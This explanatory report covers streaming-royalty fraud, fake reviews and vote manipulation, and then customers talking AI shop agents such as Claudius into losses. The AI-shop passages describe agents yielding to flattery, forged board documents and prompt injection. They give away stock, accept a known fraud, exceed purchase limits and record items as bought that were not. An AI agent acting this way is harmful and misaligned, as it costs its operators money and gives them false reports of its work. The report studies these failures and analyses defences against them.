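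Spotify also began charging labels and distributors for each track with blatantly fake plays. Apple Music is raising its penalties for people it catches using bots to inflate their plays, according to IBTimes UK's *First Music Streaming Fraud Case*. Charging distributors makes sense because they can see a customer's whole catalogue, and a distributor that expects to pay for fraud has a reason to question whether one man could record 55 songs a day. A musician with one song could afford a charge of $10 per track, but the total for a catalogue of 100,000 would be $1 million if the service caught every track.

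A third approach changes how the service divides the money. The table applies three formulas to the earlier example, in which the fraudster paid $100 for ten accounts.

| Payout formula | Fraudster receives | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool, every play counts | $1,947 | $5,123 |
| Shared pool, only 1,000 plays a month count per account | $139 | $6,931 |
| Each account's $7 goes only to the music it played | $70 | $7,000 |

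The last formula caps losses, since no account can pay out more than it brought in. The fraudster loses $30 however many songs his bots play. He could still profit by taking over accounts that other people pay for, and $30 would not deter a musician who wanted fake plays to win recommendations. Compared with a shared pool, the formula would also move money from honest artists whose fans play music all day to those whose fans listen only occasionally.

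In 2023, Deezer introduced a different formula in France that gives double weight to artists with at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 listeners. This helps against a fraudster with a handful of accounts, but Smith had up to 10,000, enough to give many invented artists 500 listeners each.

### The cost to small artists

As many as 97% of Spotify's artists earned less than $1,000 in 2021, according to Popular Science, so rules aimed at small sums affect many honest artists. At 0.3 cents a play, a song that just misses the 1,000-play minimum costs its artist about $3. A musician with 50 songs at 900 plays each would lose $135 a year, and the money would go to more popular songs. Deezer's double weighting similarly favours artists who already have an audience.

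False accusations can harm an artist much more. Smith told a service in 2019 that he had only hired promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. He was lying, but an honest musician whose promoter had secretly used bots would say the same thing. Explaining exactly how the service detected the fake plays would teach fraudsters what to avoid, but without an explanation the musician has little basis for an appeal. Charging the distributor for fake plays makes this worse, because the distributor may pass the charge on to the musician or drop a customer who earns it only a few dollars a year.

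Deezer's detector probably also makes some mistakes. If Deezer receives about 90,000 human-made tracks a day and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, it would mislabel nine a day, or about 3,300 a year. The musicians who made them would lose their place in recommendations and have an AI label on their work. Even when the detector is right, people who openly make music with AI and have real listeners also lose their recommendations.

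There is little evidence that any of these measures has reduced fraud. The law firm Venable (2026) cites a service that removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months, but that number measures only what the service caught, and it could rise because fraud was increasing. AI uploads to Deezer roughly tripled in the year after it began labelling them. This doesn't prove that the labels failed, because distributors send the same track to many services and an uploader may not care what happens on one of them. A better test would compare the share of fake plays before and after a rule change, using the same detector throughout. Deezer's published rates of 8% and 85% don't allow this comparison, because both are for 2025, before it announced the deletions.

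## Fake reviews and votes that move rankings

Michael Smith earned royalties on fake plays even if nobody heard the songs, but a fake review earns its buyer money only after it persuades a real customer, often by moving a product up a ranking that many customers see.

### From ratings to a ranking

The simplest ranking sorts items by average rating. Suppose a novel has 20 honest ratings averaging 3.0 stars, and a rival has 500 averaging 4.2. The novel's publisher needs 31 fake five-star ratings to overtake the rival, because (20 × 3 + 31 × 5) / 51 is about 4.22. If the novel had 2,000 honest ratings with the same average, the publisher would need more than 3,000 fakes.

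A shop can make small numbers of ratings count for less by adding the same imaginary, middling ratings to every item. With 50 extra ratings of 3.5 stars on each book, the publisher would need 64 fakes instead of 31, but a good new book with honest ratings would also take longer to climb the rankings.

Many recommenders instead predict what a particular user will like. A basic method compares the user's past ratings with everyone else's, finds the most similar users who have rated the item, and averages their ratings of it. Suppose the recommender uses the 20 most similar users, and a reader called Ana agrees with the novel's 20 honest raters on about six books in ten. The recommender predicts that Ana will rate the novel 3.0.

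If the publisher's 31 fake profiles rate only the novel, they have no other book in common with Ana, so the recommender ignores them. But the publisher can also have each profile give popular books the ratings most readers gave them. If Ana has mainstream tastes, the fakes might agree with her on nine books in ten, and the 20 profiles most similar to hers would then all be fake.

| Method | Before the fakes | 31 fakes rate only the novel | 31 fakes also rate popular books |
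|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Average of the 20 most similar people | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Matching similar users therefore defeats crude attacks but makes careful ones more effective. A reader with unusual tastes would see little change, since the fake users don't resemble her. Computer scientists call such attacks "shilling", after the accomplices who pose as satisfied customers. Shyong Lam and John Riedl were testing them on film ratings by 2004.

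### Buying reviews through Facebook

Sellers on Amazon often hire real customers to write reviews instead of inventing profiles. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked this trade in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews.

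An earlier version of the paper (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes how a purchase worked. A seller posted a picture of the product. The reviewer found it on Amazon by searching for keywords, because a direct link might have alerted Amazon, and paid the full price. The seller usually asked the reviewer to wait ten days before posting a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. About 15% of products came with an extra payment, which averaged $6.24.

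Research assistants picked posts from the groups roughly at random and identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. Few were new or badly rated. Their average rating was 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them in a group, though earlier fake reviews may have raised that rating. Half had at least 45 reviews.

Once a seller began recruiting paid reviewers, the average rating in a week's new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20, though some of those sales were to the paid reviewers. Many sellers also cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so these changes alone don't show what the reviews achieved.

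In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than normal. The sellers of 74 of the products had started recruiting paid reviewers around then, but gained hardly any reviews. He and colleagues used these products as a comparison group for those whose sellers had recruited at other times, which helped to separate the causes.

Amazon gives its best-selling product a sales rank of 1, so lower numbers are better. The fake reviews made the rank number about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been, with a margin of error from about 14% to 45%. A 31% reduction would move a product from 10,000th to about 6,900th. The paper calls the effect a 45.5% reduction, but that figure is how much higher the rank number was for products hit by the purge. The purge coincided with the start of the pandemic in the US, when demand for some products changed abruptly. The researchers adjusted for changes that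 affected all products in a given week, but not for those that affected only some kinds. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, which makes the result more credible.

### What happened to the products afterwards

Fake reviews could in theory be a harmless form of advertising. If good products gain the most from attention, their sellers have the most reason to buy reviews. A new product might also need a few reviews before anyone will try it.

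The evidence mostly contradicts this. Sales and ratings fell after sellers stopped recruiting, and the share of new reviews with one star rose by about 70%. Part of that rise occurred because paid five-star reviews were no longer diluting the bad ones. But average ratings also ended up lower than when recruiting began, which dilution can't explain. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after recruiting ended.

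The one-star reviews posted after the campaigns tended to contain words such as "broke" and "waste money", while earlier ones more often mentioned specific product features. The difference in wording was modest, since a program trained to tell the two groups apart was right only 61% of the time.

### How slow deletion leaves a profit

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with about 23% on competing products whose sellers the researchers had not seen buying reviews. Deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photos than those that stayed, which suggests that Amazon was fairly good at choosing which to delete. However, half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, and the average was more than 100 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted no more than six days.

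He and colleagues give a formula for the number of extra sales that would pay for one fake review:

extra sales = (1 − m + t + f + c) / (m − c)

Suppose an Amazon seller charges $25 for a product that costs $15 to make, a margin of 40% before fees. Sales tax is 6.56%, PayPal's fee is 2.9%, and Amazon's commission is 8%, as it is for many products. A fake review then costs the seller about $19.40, of which $15 is for the product and the rest is for tax and fees. Each extra sale earns $8 after commission, so the review pays for itself after about 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, it would take about eight. Fake reviews therefore cost the least, relative to what they earn, for sellers who charge high prices for cheaply made goods.

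As an invented example, suppose each fake review of the first product brings in one extra sale every two weeks while it is up. If Amazon deletes the reviews after 14 days, the seller loses about $11 on each one. If Amazon takes 53 days, the seller makes about $11 on each. The seller profits from any review that stays up longer than about 34 days, even if Amazon eventually finds every fake. In practice, sales faded within weeks of a campaign ending, so sellers probably made most of their money early, which helps them further.

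The products kept their better position in Amazon's search results for at least two months after the recruiting ended, even as Amazon deleted their reviews. The researchers also didn't see Amazon ban many of the sellers. They suggest moving a product down the search results when Amazon deletes its fake reviews, which could make a profitable campaign very unprofitable. This would work less well if Amazon's detector often made mistakes, because honest sellers would then lose sales as well as reviews.

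### One false upvote

Buying reviews helped new products most. For those with at most eight reviews and no more than four months on Amazon, the sales rank number fell by about 40% in the first two weeks of recruiting reviewers, compared with about 21% for other products. The new products' average rating didn't rise, since many already had five stars from a handful of reviews. The larger number of reviews may have mattered more to customers than the rating.

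Early votes on a social site carry extra weight because they determine who sees a post. Suppose two equally good posts appear at once. The site puts the one with more votes on top, where 100 people read it each hour, while 50 read the one below. One reader in ten upvotes. If a single fake upvote puts one post on top, after five hours that post has 51 votes, 50 of them real, and the other has 25.

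Unlike the readers in this example, real readers influence one another. In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias*, reported an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, which covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers gave some comments a false upvote and others a false downvote. They had to choose the comments at random because a comment with a high score might otherwise simply be good.

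A false upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely. It raised comments' final scores by 25% on average, according to a summary by one of the researchers (Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). The false votes led more people to vote, but Taylor reports little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect came from readers changing their opinion of the comment.

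False downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Some readers also downvoted the comment, while others upvoted it to correct its score, and the two reactions cancelled out. Perhaps a negative score on a decent comment seems unfair, whereas hardly anyone feels a need to correct a score that is one point too high. The site's users also tended to upvote in general. The result might not apply to a site that hides comments with low scores, because readers can't upvote a comment they never see.

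Amazon sellers also seem to prefer praising their own products to sabotaging their rivals'. Sherry He and colleagues saw them buying only positive reviews. This is probably because a seller who wants a fake bad review of a rival's product has to pay full price for the product, and the customers the review drives away may go to another competitor.

Quality limits the effect of early luck. *The difference between a herd and a crowd* describes an experiment that divided people into separate groups and let them choose songs. When people could see what others in their group had chosen, a song's success varied much more from group to group. Even so, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well. A false early vote should therefore make the most difference to items of middling quality, which make up most of a typical ranking.

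### Reviews by language models

Fake reviewers can now use language models to write their reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could distinguish fake product reviews written by language models from real ones, which makes detection from wording alone much less promising. This finding does not show that such reviews move rankings more than human-written ones.

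Language models probably lower the cost of Amazon's paid reviews only slightly. In the example above, nearly all of the $19.40 goes to the product, fees and tax, and reviewers often write the text for no payment beyond the free product. The saving is much larger on sites where anyone can post a review or comment without buying anything, because writing the text is most of the work there. With a model, one person with many accounts could post hundreds of different comments in an afternoon.

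### Shops that hold back bad reviews

A shop can also distort its own ratings. Customers then see the same kind of misleading score, but this report does not count it as gaming because the operator intends the result. In November 2026, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The case also concerned late deliveries and the origin of cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein did not admit liability.

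According to the complaint, Shein automatically approved certain four- and five-star reviews but put those with one to three stars through additional checks. It also allegedly excluded reviews of returned products. Radar Digital's *FTC formalizes US$ 100 million settlement with Shein* (2026) notes that the settlement still needed a judge's approval.

Holding back a few bad reviews can raise a product's average rating as much as buying many good ones. Suppose 60 customers give a dress five stars and 40 give it two, for an average of 3.8. If half of the two-star reviews never appear, the average rises to 4.25. A seller would have to buy 60 fake five-star reviews to get the same result.

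### Verified purchases and account history

Many shops mark reviews from people who bought the product, but Amazon's "verified purchase" label is a poor guide to whether a review is honest. Among the products in the Facebook study, 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted had the label, as did 96% of those it kept. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) lists several methods, uncovered by journalists, that companies use to get round the label. They give away products in exchange for praise, post parcels to random addresses so that an account has a purchase on record, or take over reviews that customers wrote for a different product.

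The label is still useful because it forces the seller to pay for each review. Without it, the $19.40 in the example would fall to the cost of a few minutes of typing. It also protects sellers from rivals, who would have to buy a product to attack it. But a shop that ignored all unverified reviews would also ignore honest ones from people who received the product as a gift or bought it elsewhere.

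Giving less weight to new accounts has a similar drawback. If a rating from an account with no history counted a fifth as much as one from an established account, the 31 fake profiles would lift the novel's plain average only to about 3.5, well below its rival's. But ratings from genuine newcomers would also lose four-fifths of their weight. The sellers on Facebook had already adapted by recruiting only people with past reviews, so the weighting would do little against them except make established accounts more valuable.

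### Hiding early scores

A site can hide a comment's score for its first few hours so that readers form their own opinions. This should weaken the herding that Muchnik and colleagues measured. It would not help with the two posts in the earlier example if the site still ranked them by the hidden votes. The site would also have to show new posts in random order, and readers would then spend more time on bad ones.

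Hiding the scores also keeps readers from correcting a false downvote, because they can't see that the score is wrong. If a shop delays showing scores, customers who buy in the first weeks get no warning of a dangerous or defective product, and an honest new seller has no scores to show them.

### Detection from shared reviewers

Paid reviewers tend to review the same products, which is harder to disguise than the wording of a review. *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) describes an early method that flagged groups of people who had all reviewed the same products. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to products from the Facebook groups and to similar products the researchers had not seen there.

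The researchers linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. The most useful clue was how often the products linked to a given product were also linked to each other. An ordinary lamp and kettle may share a reviewer by chance, but a few thousand people working through the same Facebook groups produce a dense cluster of linked products. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

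| Evidence used | Fake-review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| All evidence, including dates and photos | 83% | 12% |

A seller could avoid the cluster by finding reviewers outside the groups, but that would be slower and more expensive.

The errors would be a serious problem in a shop where most sellers are honest. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 products have bought reviews. Using shared reviewers alone, the program would catch about 800 of them and wrongly flag about 1,450 others, so nearly two in three flags would be wrong. The real error rate may be lower, because some of the "other" products probably had reviews bought through channels the researchers didn't watch. Likewise, the 23% of reviews that Amazon deleted from competing products could be undetected fakes or honest customers' opinions.

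A shop could use such a program to decide which products a person should examine first. The shop could also wait a few weeks before counting new five-star reviews of flagged products. That would deny dishonest sellers the early sales that make fake reviews profitable, while honest sellers flagged by mistake would face a delay instead of a ban.

### Lawsuits and the 2024 rule

Amazon has also acted against the market for paid reviews. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services (2021)* found more than 100 Facebook groups that traded in reviews, most of which Facebook took down after an Amazon lawsuit. A study by He and colleagues also saw Facebook delete groups from time to time, but new ones quickly replaced them. Stopping the advertising might do more than deleting groups, since three-quarters of the paid reviewers interviewed for the 2021 paper said that targeted Facebook adverts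 had introduced them to the trade.

In August 2024 the FTC announced a rule that bans businesses from writing, selling or buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. The ban covers buyers who knew or should have known that the reviews were fake. A business also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, which is what happens in the Facebook trade, but it may offer a reward that doesn't depend on what the review says (FTC, 2024). The rule also covers the sale of fake followers and views, and some ways of suppressing bad reviews.

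Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). A seller who makes $11 from a fake review would lose money on average if the chance of paying that much were as low as one in 4,800. But enforcement has been slow. The rule took effect in October 2024, and the FTC took its first public step on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies (Inside Privacy). The letters were not findings that any of the companies had broken the rule.

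Many sellers may also be beyond the FTC's reach. In their study, He and colleagues found US trademark records for about 70% of the products, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China. The FTC would have to identify such a seller and collect the money abroad. Amazon can lower the product in its search results without doing either.

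## Customers who talk AI shop agents into losing money

An Amazon seller spends about $19 on a fake review before earning anything back, but a customer may get free goods from a shop run by a language model just by asking, perhaps repeatedly.

An ordinary checkout program accepts only fixed forms of input, so it rejects "charge me nothing" if somebody types it into the box for the card number. A language model receives everything as text, including the operator's instructions, its own notes and the customer's messages. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions first, but this is a learned tendency that customers can sometimes overcome. A customer's message can therefore work as a command as well as a request, just as text on a web page can sway an AI system's answers.

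Developers also train these models to be helpful to the person they are talking to. This is useful when a customer has a faulty kettle, but it can also lead the model to agree when a customer asks for 90% off. Anyone who has haggled already knows how to push for a discount, whereas Larsen and Veiby had to study Timber Hill's program before they could predict what it would do.

### Tay and the one-dollar car

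In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned partly from what they wrote. Within hours, users got it to post racist and abusive messages, in some cases simply by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day and apologised. Tay did not sell anything or spend money, so the harm was to Microsoft's reputation and to the people who read the abuse.

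In December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with whatever he said. He then offered $1 for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted, calling the deal legally binding. The dealer never sold him the car and took the chatbot down. The dealer lost no money because the chatbot could only write messages and could not complete a sale.

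### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, to let its AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent was nicknamed Claudius. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, the shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment.

Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and played the part of the wholesaler. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

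Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and other customers used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The cubes began as one employee's joke and became a craze. Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost, and the shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell at a loss.

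Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. Suppose an item costs the shop $10 and normally sells for $12, or $9 with the discount. If 99 of every 100 buyers are employees, the average price is $9.03, so the shop loses an average of 97 cents per item. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius praised the point and later announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

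The shop lost money overall, but customers did not cause all of the losses. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it tried to sell Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It did refuse to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but those requests are easier to recognise as a problem than a request for a discount, which looks like ordinary shopping.

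### Seven machines and a happy hour

By August 2025 Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and models from several developers had run them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. The agents often gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to.

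One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for $50,000 of this credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay with the credit he was buying. Another customer had earlier persuaded it to put "trust" and "business" scores in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent was focusing more on those scores than on profit.

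Andon Labs counts the credit as a direct loss of $49,000, though the machine had only about $1,000 in its account and could not have honoured the credit. The agent later estimated that filling the happy-hour orders would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. After someone asked whether the shop could afford the promotion, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders.

In another office, the agent could see only the names of people who messaged it on Slack. People there set up a profile that matched an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got one, because a person had to approve every purchase.

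### What changed in the second phase

In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The shop had expanded to New York and London, and few weeks still ended in a loss. Anthropic gave some indications of how much profit each change added, but did not measure it.

| Change | What it did | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
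| Procedures for checking cost and delivery before quoting | raised prices and lengthened promised waits | among the most useful changes, in Anthropic's view |
| Records of customers and of what each item had cost | made accidental sales below cost less likely | not measured separately |
| Payment links | let the shop collect money before ordering | not measured separately |
| A supervising agent | cut discounts but allowed more refunds and credit | may have reduced it |
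| A separate agent for custom merchandise | left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink | many of its products made a decent profit |

The supervising agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. After Anthropic introduced it, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

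Replacing discounts with refunds can cost a shop money. Suppose everything sells for $10 and a discount takes off $2. Cutting discounts from 100 to 20 a month saves the shop $160, but if refunds rise from 10 to 30, it loses an extra $200. Anthropic published the percentages without the amounts, so the net effect on its shop is unknown, but it suspected that the business had become profitable despite its supervisor. The supervisor and the shop agent used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses.

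The results improved partly because of the new design, but also because the models were better and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. Many had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. One employee got both agents to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. The agents dropped the plan when a colleague told them about the law. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, another employee persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius then announced that this colleague had been elected to run the business, and the project's human overseers had to retake control.

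### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

Anthropic's employees knew a great deal about language models, so their success did not show what outsiders could do. In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists try. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how Claudius ran a machine in the paper's newsroom for three weeks, starting with $1,000.

For the first week Claudius used the older Sonnet 3.7, and the reporter Joanna Stern had to approve its purchases. With only a few people in the chat, it refused to buy a PlayStation 5. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages on a made-up story about the machine's origins, until Claudius announced that everything would be free for two hours. A colleague then cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut all prices to zero indefinitely. It also ordered a PlayStation,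 wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent then took over, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. It could now place orders of up to $80 without approval. The journalist who had won the free period returned with forged company documents in which the board supposedly suspended the supervisor's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius warned the supervisor that this looked like fraud, and the supervisor asked for confirmation from a board member. After the two agents exchanged more messages, the supervisor accepted the documents anyway, and everything was free again.

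The agents correctly identified the trick but still gave in to it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model had more trouble keeping track of its goals because messages and instructions had accumulated. Anthropic also noted that this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the one it offers the public.

The trial limited what Claudius could buy but not what it could charge, so nothing outside the model stopped it from setting a price of zero. The limit on orders was also weak, because twelve $80 orders would use up $960 of a $1,000 budget. If Stern approved the PlayStation, as that week's rules imply, human approval did not prevent the most extravagant purchase of the trial. She had little reason to refuse, because she was there to see what would happen and wasn't spending her own money.

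### Sellers who mislead a buyer's agent

A shop can also exploit weaknesses in its customers' AI agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents bought meals and building work from businesses' agents. The main version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged them, received offers and paid for one.

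The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met all of the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the items the customer wanted, so a meal that normally cost $20 had a value of $40. An agent that bought the right meal for $18 scored $22, while one that paid $18 for a meal without an essential dish scored −$18.

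To test manipulation, the researchers gave some businesses misleading descriptions. Some descriptions claimed false awards or popularity, or warned that rivals' food was unsafe. Others used prompt injection, text that poses as instructions from someone with authority over the agent.

| Customer's agent | False awards and popularity | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | almost no effect | almost no effect |
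| GPT-4.1 | little effect | little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | little effect | some effect from the strongest version |
| GPT-4o | some effect | often took all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b (small open models) | clear effect | often took all payments |

Another open model, Qwen3-14b, completed too few purchases to show much either way.

Every model chose the first offer it received 60 to 100% of the time. Even Sonnet 4.5, which was almost immune to false descriptions, took the first offer every time in some tests. A business could therefore win sales from these agents by replying quickly, without lying. The marketplace could prevent this by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together in random order.

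Long lists also led to worse choices. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A seller might be able to exploit this by creating dozens of irrelevant listings, though the researchers did not test that. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft Research's summary of the project, concludes that agents should help people decide rather than decide for them, and that oversight is critical when the stakes are high.

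### Shops and tests in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. At its shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). One customer asked for a discount in return for making a YouTube video about the shop and got a free sweatshirt. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna refused when an NBC News reporter tried the same approach to get a candle. The sweatshirt may have been a fair exchange for publicity, but the different answers give customers a reason to keep asking.

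These agents also waste money without any customer pushing them to. An agent running a café in Stockholm bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an agent assigned to buy supplies for the event. One used a chatbot to forge a letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior colleagues, but Vendo rejected it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo also refused to buy guns or marijuana. It did worse at ordinary work, recording items as bought when they weren't and then ordering everything the night before the conference.

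Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Fortune that he doubted humans could run a vending machine much better than the company's agent. He has an interest in that view and gave no profit figures. Vendo's rejection of the letter is encouraging after what happened in the newsroom, but its trial was short, while the newsroom test involved three weeks of pressure. Vendo's refusal to buy prohibited goods shows little progress, since Claudius had refused similar requests a year earlier.

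Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, measured how often a seller's agent could be talked into a loss. The seller had ten coffee beans, worth $4 each to the seller and $8 each to the buyer, who had $30. Any price between $4 and $8 a bean therefore benefited both. They used a model to invent about 30,000 negotiating ploys, many of them absurd, from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, and gave these to the buyer's agent. In 1,000 rounds without the ploys, two copies of GPT-5.1 always agreed on a price that benefited both, but some sellers accepted less than $4 a bean when the buyer's agent had the ploys.

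| Seller's model | Share of negotiations ending in a loss | Tries for an even chance of one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | about 350 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% | about 140 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 4 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes every try has the same chance of success. A few coffee beans would not be worth an afternoon of 140 negotiations to a person typing alone, but a simple bot could run them unattended and then reuse the tactic that worked.

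### Whether better models end the problem

There is good evidence that stronger models are harder to exploit. Qwen3-4B made losing deals about 34 times as often as GPT-5.1, and in the simulated marketplace the leading models resisted most of the lies that misled small ones. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the best current ones are probably harder to fool than those tested.

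But a good test result guarantees little. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every false description in Magentic Marketplace, then gave away its stock in the newsroom in the same season. In the simulation, a business had only one description and a short conversation to mislead an agent. The journalists had weeks, and they could see which attempts were working and build on one another's success. A single successful attempt is also enough to make a shop agent lose money.

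Operators may also trust agents with more when the agents fail less often. If a shop replaced Qwen3-4B with GPT-5.1 and then handled 50 times as many negotiations, it would make more losing deals than before, assuming customers tried equally hard. Huang and colleagues report that related tests found a similar weakness in the newer GPT-5.4. More capable models greatly reduce the problem, but no published test so far shows that they eliminate it.

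### Limits outside the model

Operators can write "never sell below cost" in an agent's instructions, or they can make the checkout refuse such a sale. Huang and colleagues point out that written instructions work against the tricks their author can imagine. A price floor in the checkout doesn't depend on imagining any. The program accepts a sale only if

price ≥ cost × (1 + m)

where m is the smallest markup the shop will accept. In the coffee-bean game, a floor of $4 would have brought all three loss rates down to zero, whatever story the buyer told.

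The shop trials mostly support the same conclusion.

| What customers wanted | What stood in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts in several offices | instructions to the agent | customers often got them |
| Free stock in the newsroom | a supervising agent | customers got it |
| MacBooks for $5 | a person approving purchases | customers got nothing |
| A PlayStation in the newsroom | a reporter approving purchases | the shop bought it and gave it away |

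The supervising agent was separate from Claudius, but it was also a language model reading persuasive text, so it had much the same weakness as an instruction. Human approval worked when the person had a reason to say no. Human approval also stopped another agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on behalf of a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend on algorithms.

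Instructions still matter. Anthropic ranked its checking procedures, which were prompts, among its most effective changes, and better prompts also reduced unwise discounts. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped to counter exploitative requests. A price floor can prevent a loss on a tungsten cube, but it can't help the agent decide what to stock or estimate delivery times. On the present evidence, limits outside the model are better at preventing large losses, and instructions do more for everyday profit. This comparison is rough, because nobody has run two identical shops for the same customers, one with stronger instructions and the other with fixed limits.

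A limit helps only with the kind of transaction it covers. A price floor would not have stopped the refunds that replaced discounts in Anthropic's shop, the $50,000 of store credit or the onion contract. The floor also needs a cost figure that customers can't influence. If the agent enters the cost itself, customers will try to talk it into entering a lower one. Customers can also still bargain every price down to the floor, so a shop with a floor at cost might avoid losses but make no profit.

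A higher price floor can stop a shop from discounting food that is about to go off. Anthropic's supervising agent told Claudius not to sell anything at a margin below 50%. If the checkout had enforced that rule, the shop could not have sold an expiring sandwich at cost.

A cap on total losses is harder to get around because it covers every kind of giveaway. Suppose the newsroom shop had needed a person's approval to give away more once discounts below cost, refunds, credits and free items had cost it $50 in a week. It could then have given away at most $150 in three weeks without approval, however many journalists joined in. But a few pranksters could use up the week's $50 on Monday morning, and a customer who bought a spoiled sandwich on Tuesday would have to wait for a person to approve the refund.

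## Web pages written to steer the answers of AI search

A seller can influence other people's AI assistants by publishing web pages for the assistants to find. Unlike a customer who wants a discount from an AI shop agent, the seller doesn't have to talk to the AI.

### How an assistant answers from the web

When somebody asks an AI assistant about something current, the software turns the question into search queries. A search engine returns pages, and a ranking program picks the ones that seem most relevant and credible. A language model then summarises those pages, usually with links. The person sees the summary first and may never open the pages.

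The fewer pages there are on a subject, the more each one affects an AI assistant's answer. If an assistant summarises five pages about headphones, a false page has to compete with thousands of others to be included, and it still appears beside four others. If a false page is the only one that answers a question, it has no competition, and nothing contradicts it because nobody had a reason to deny the claim before it was made.

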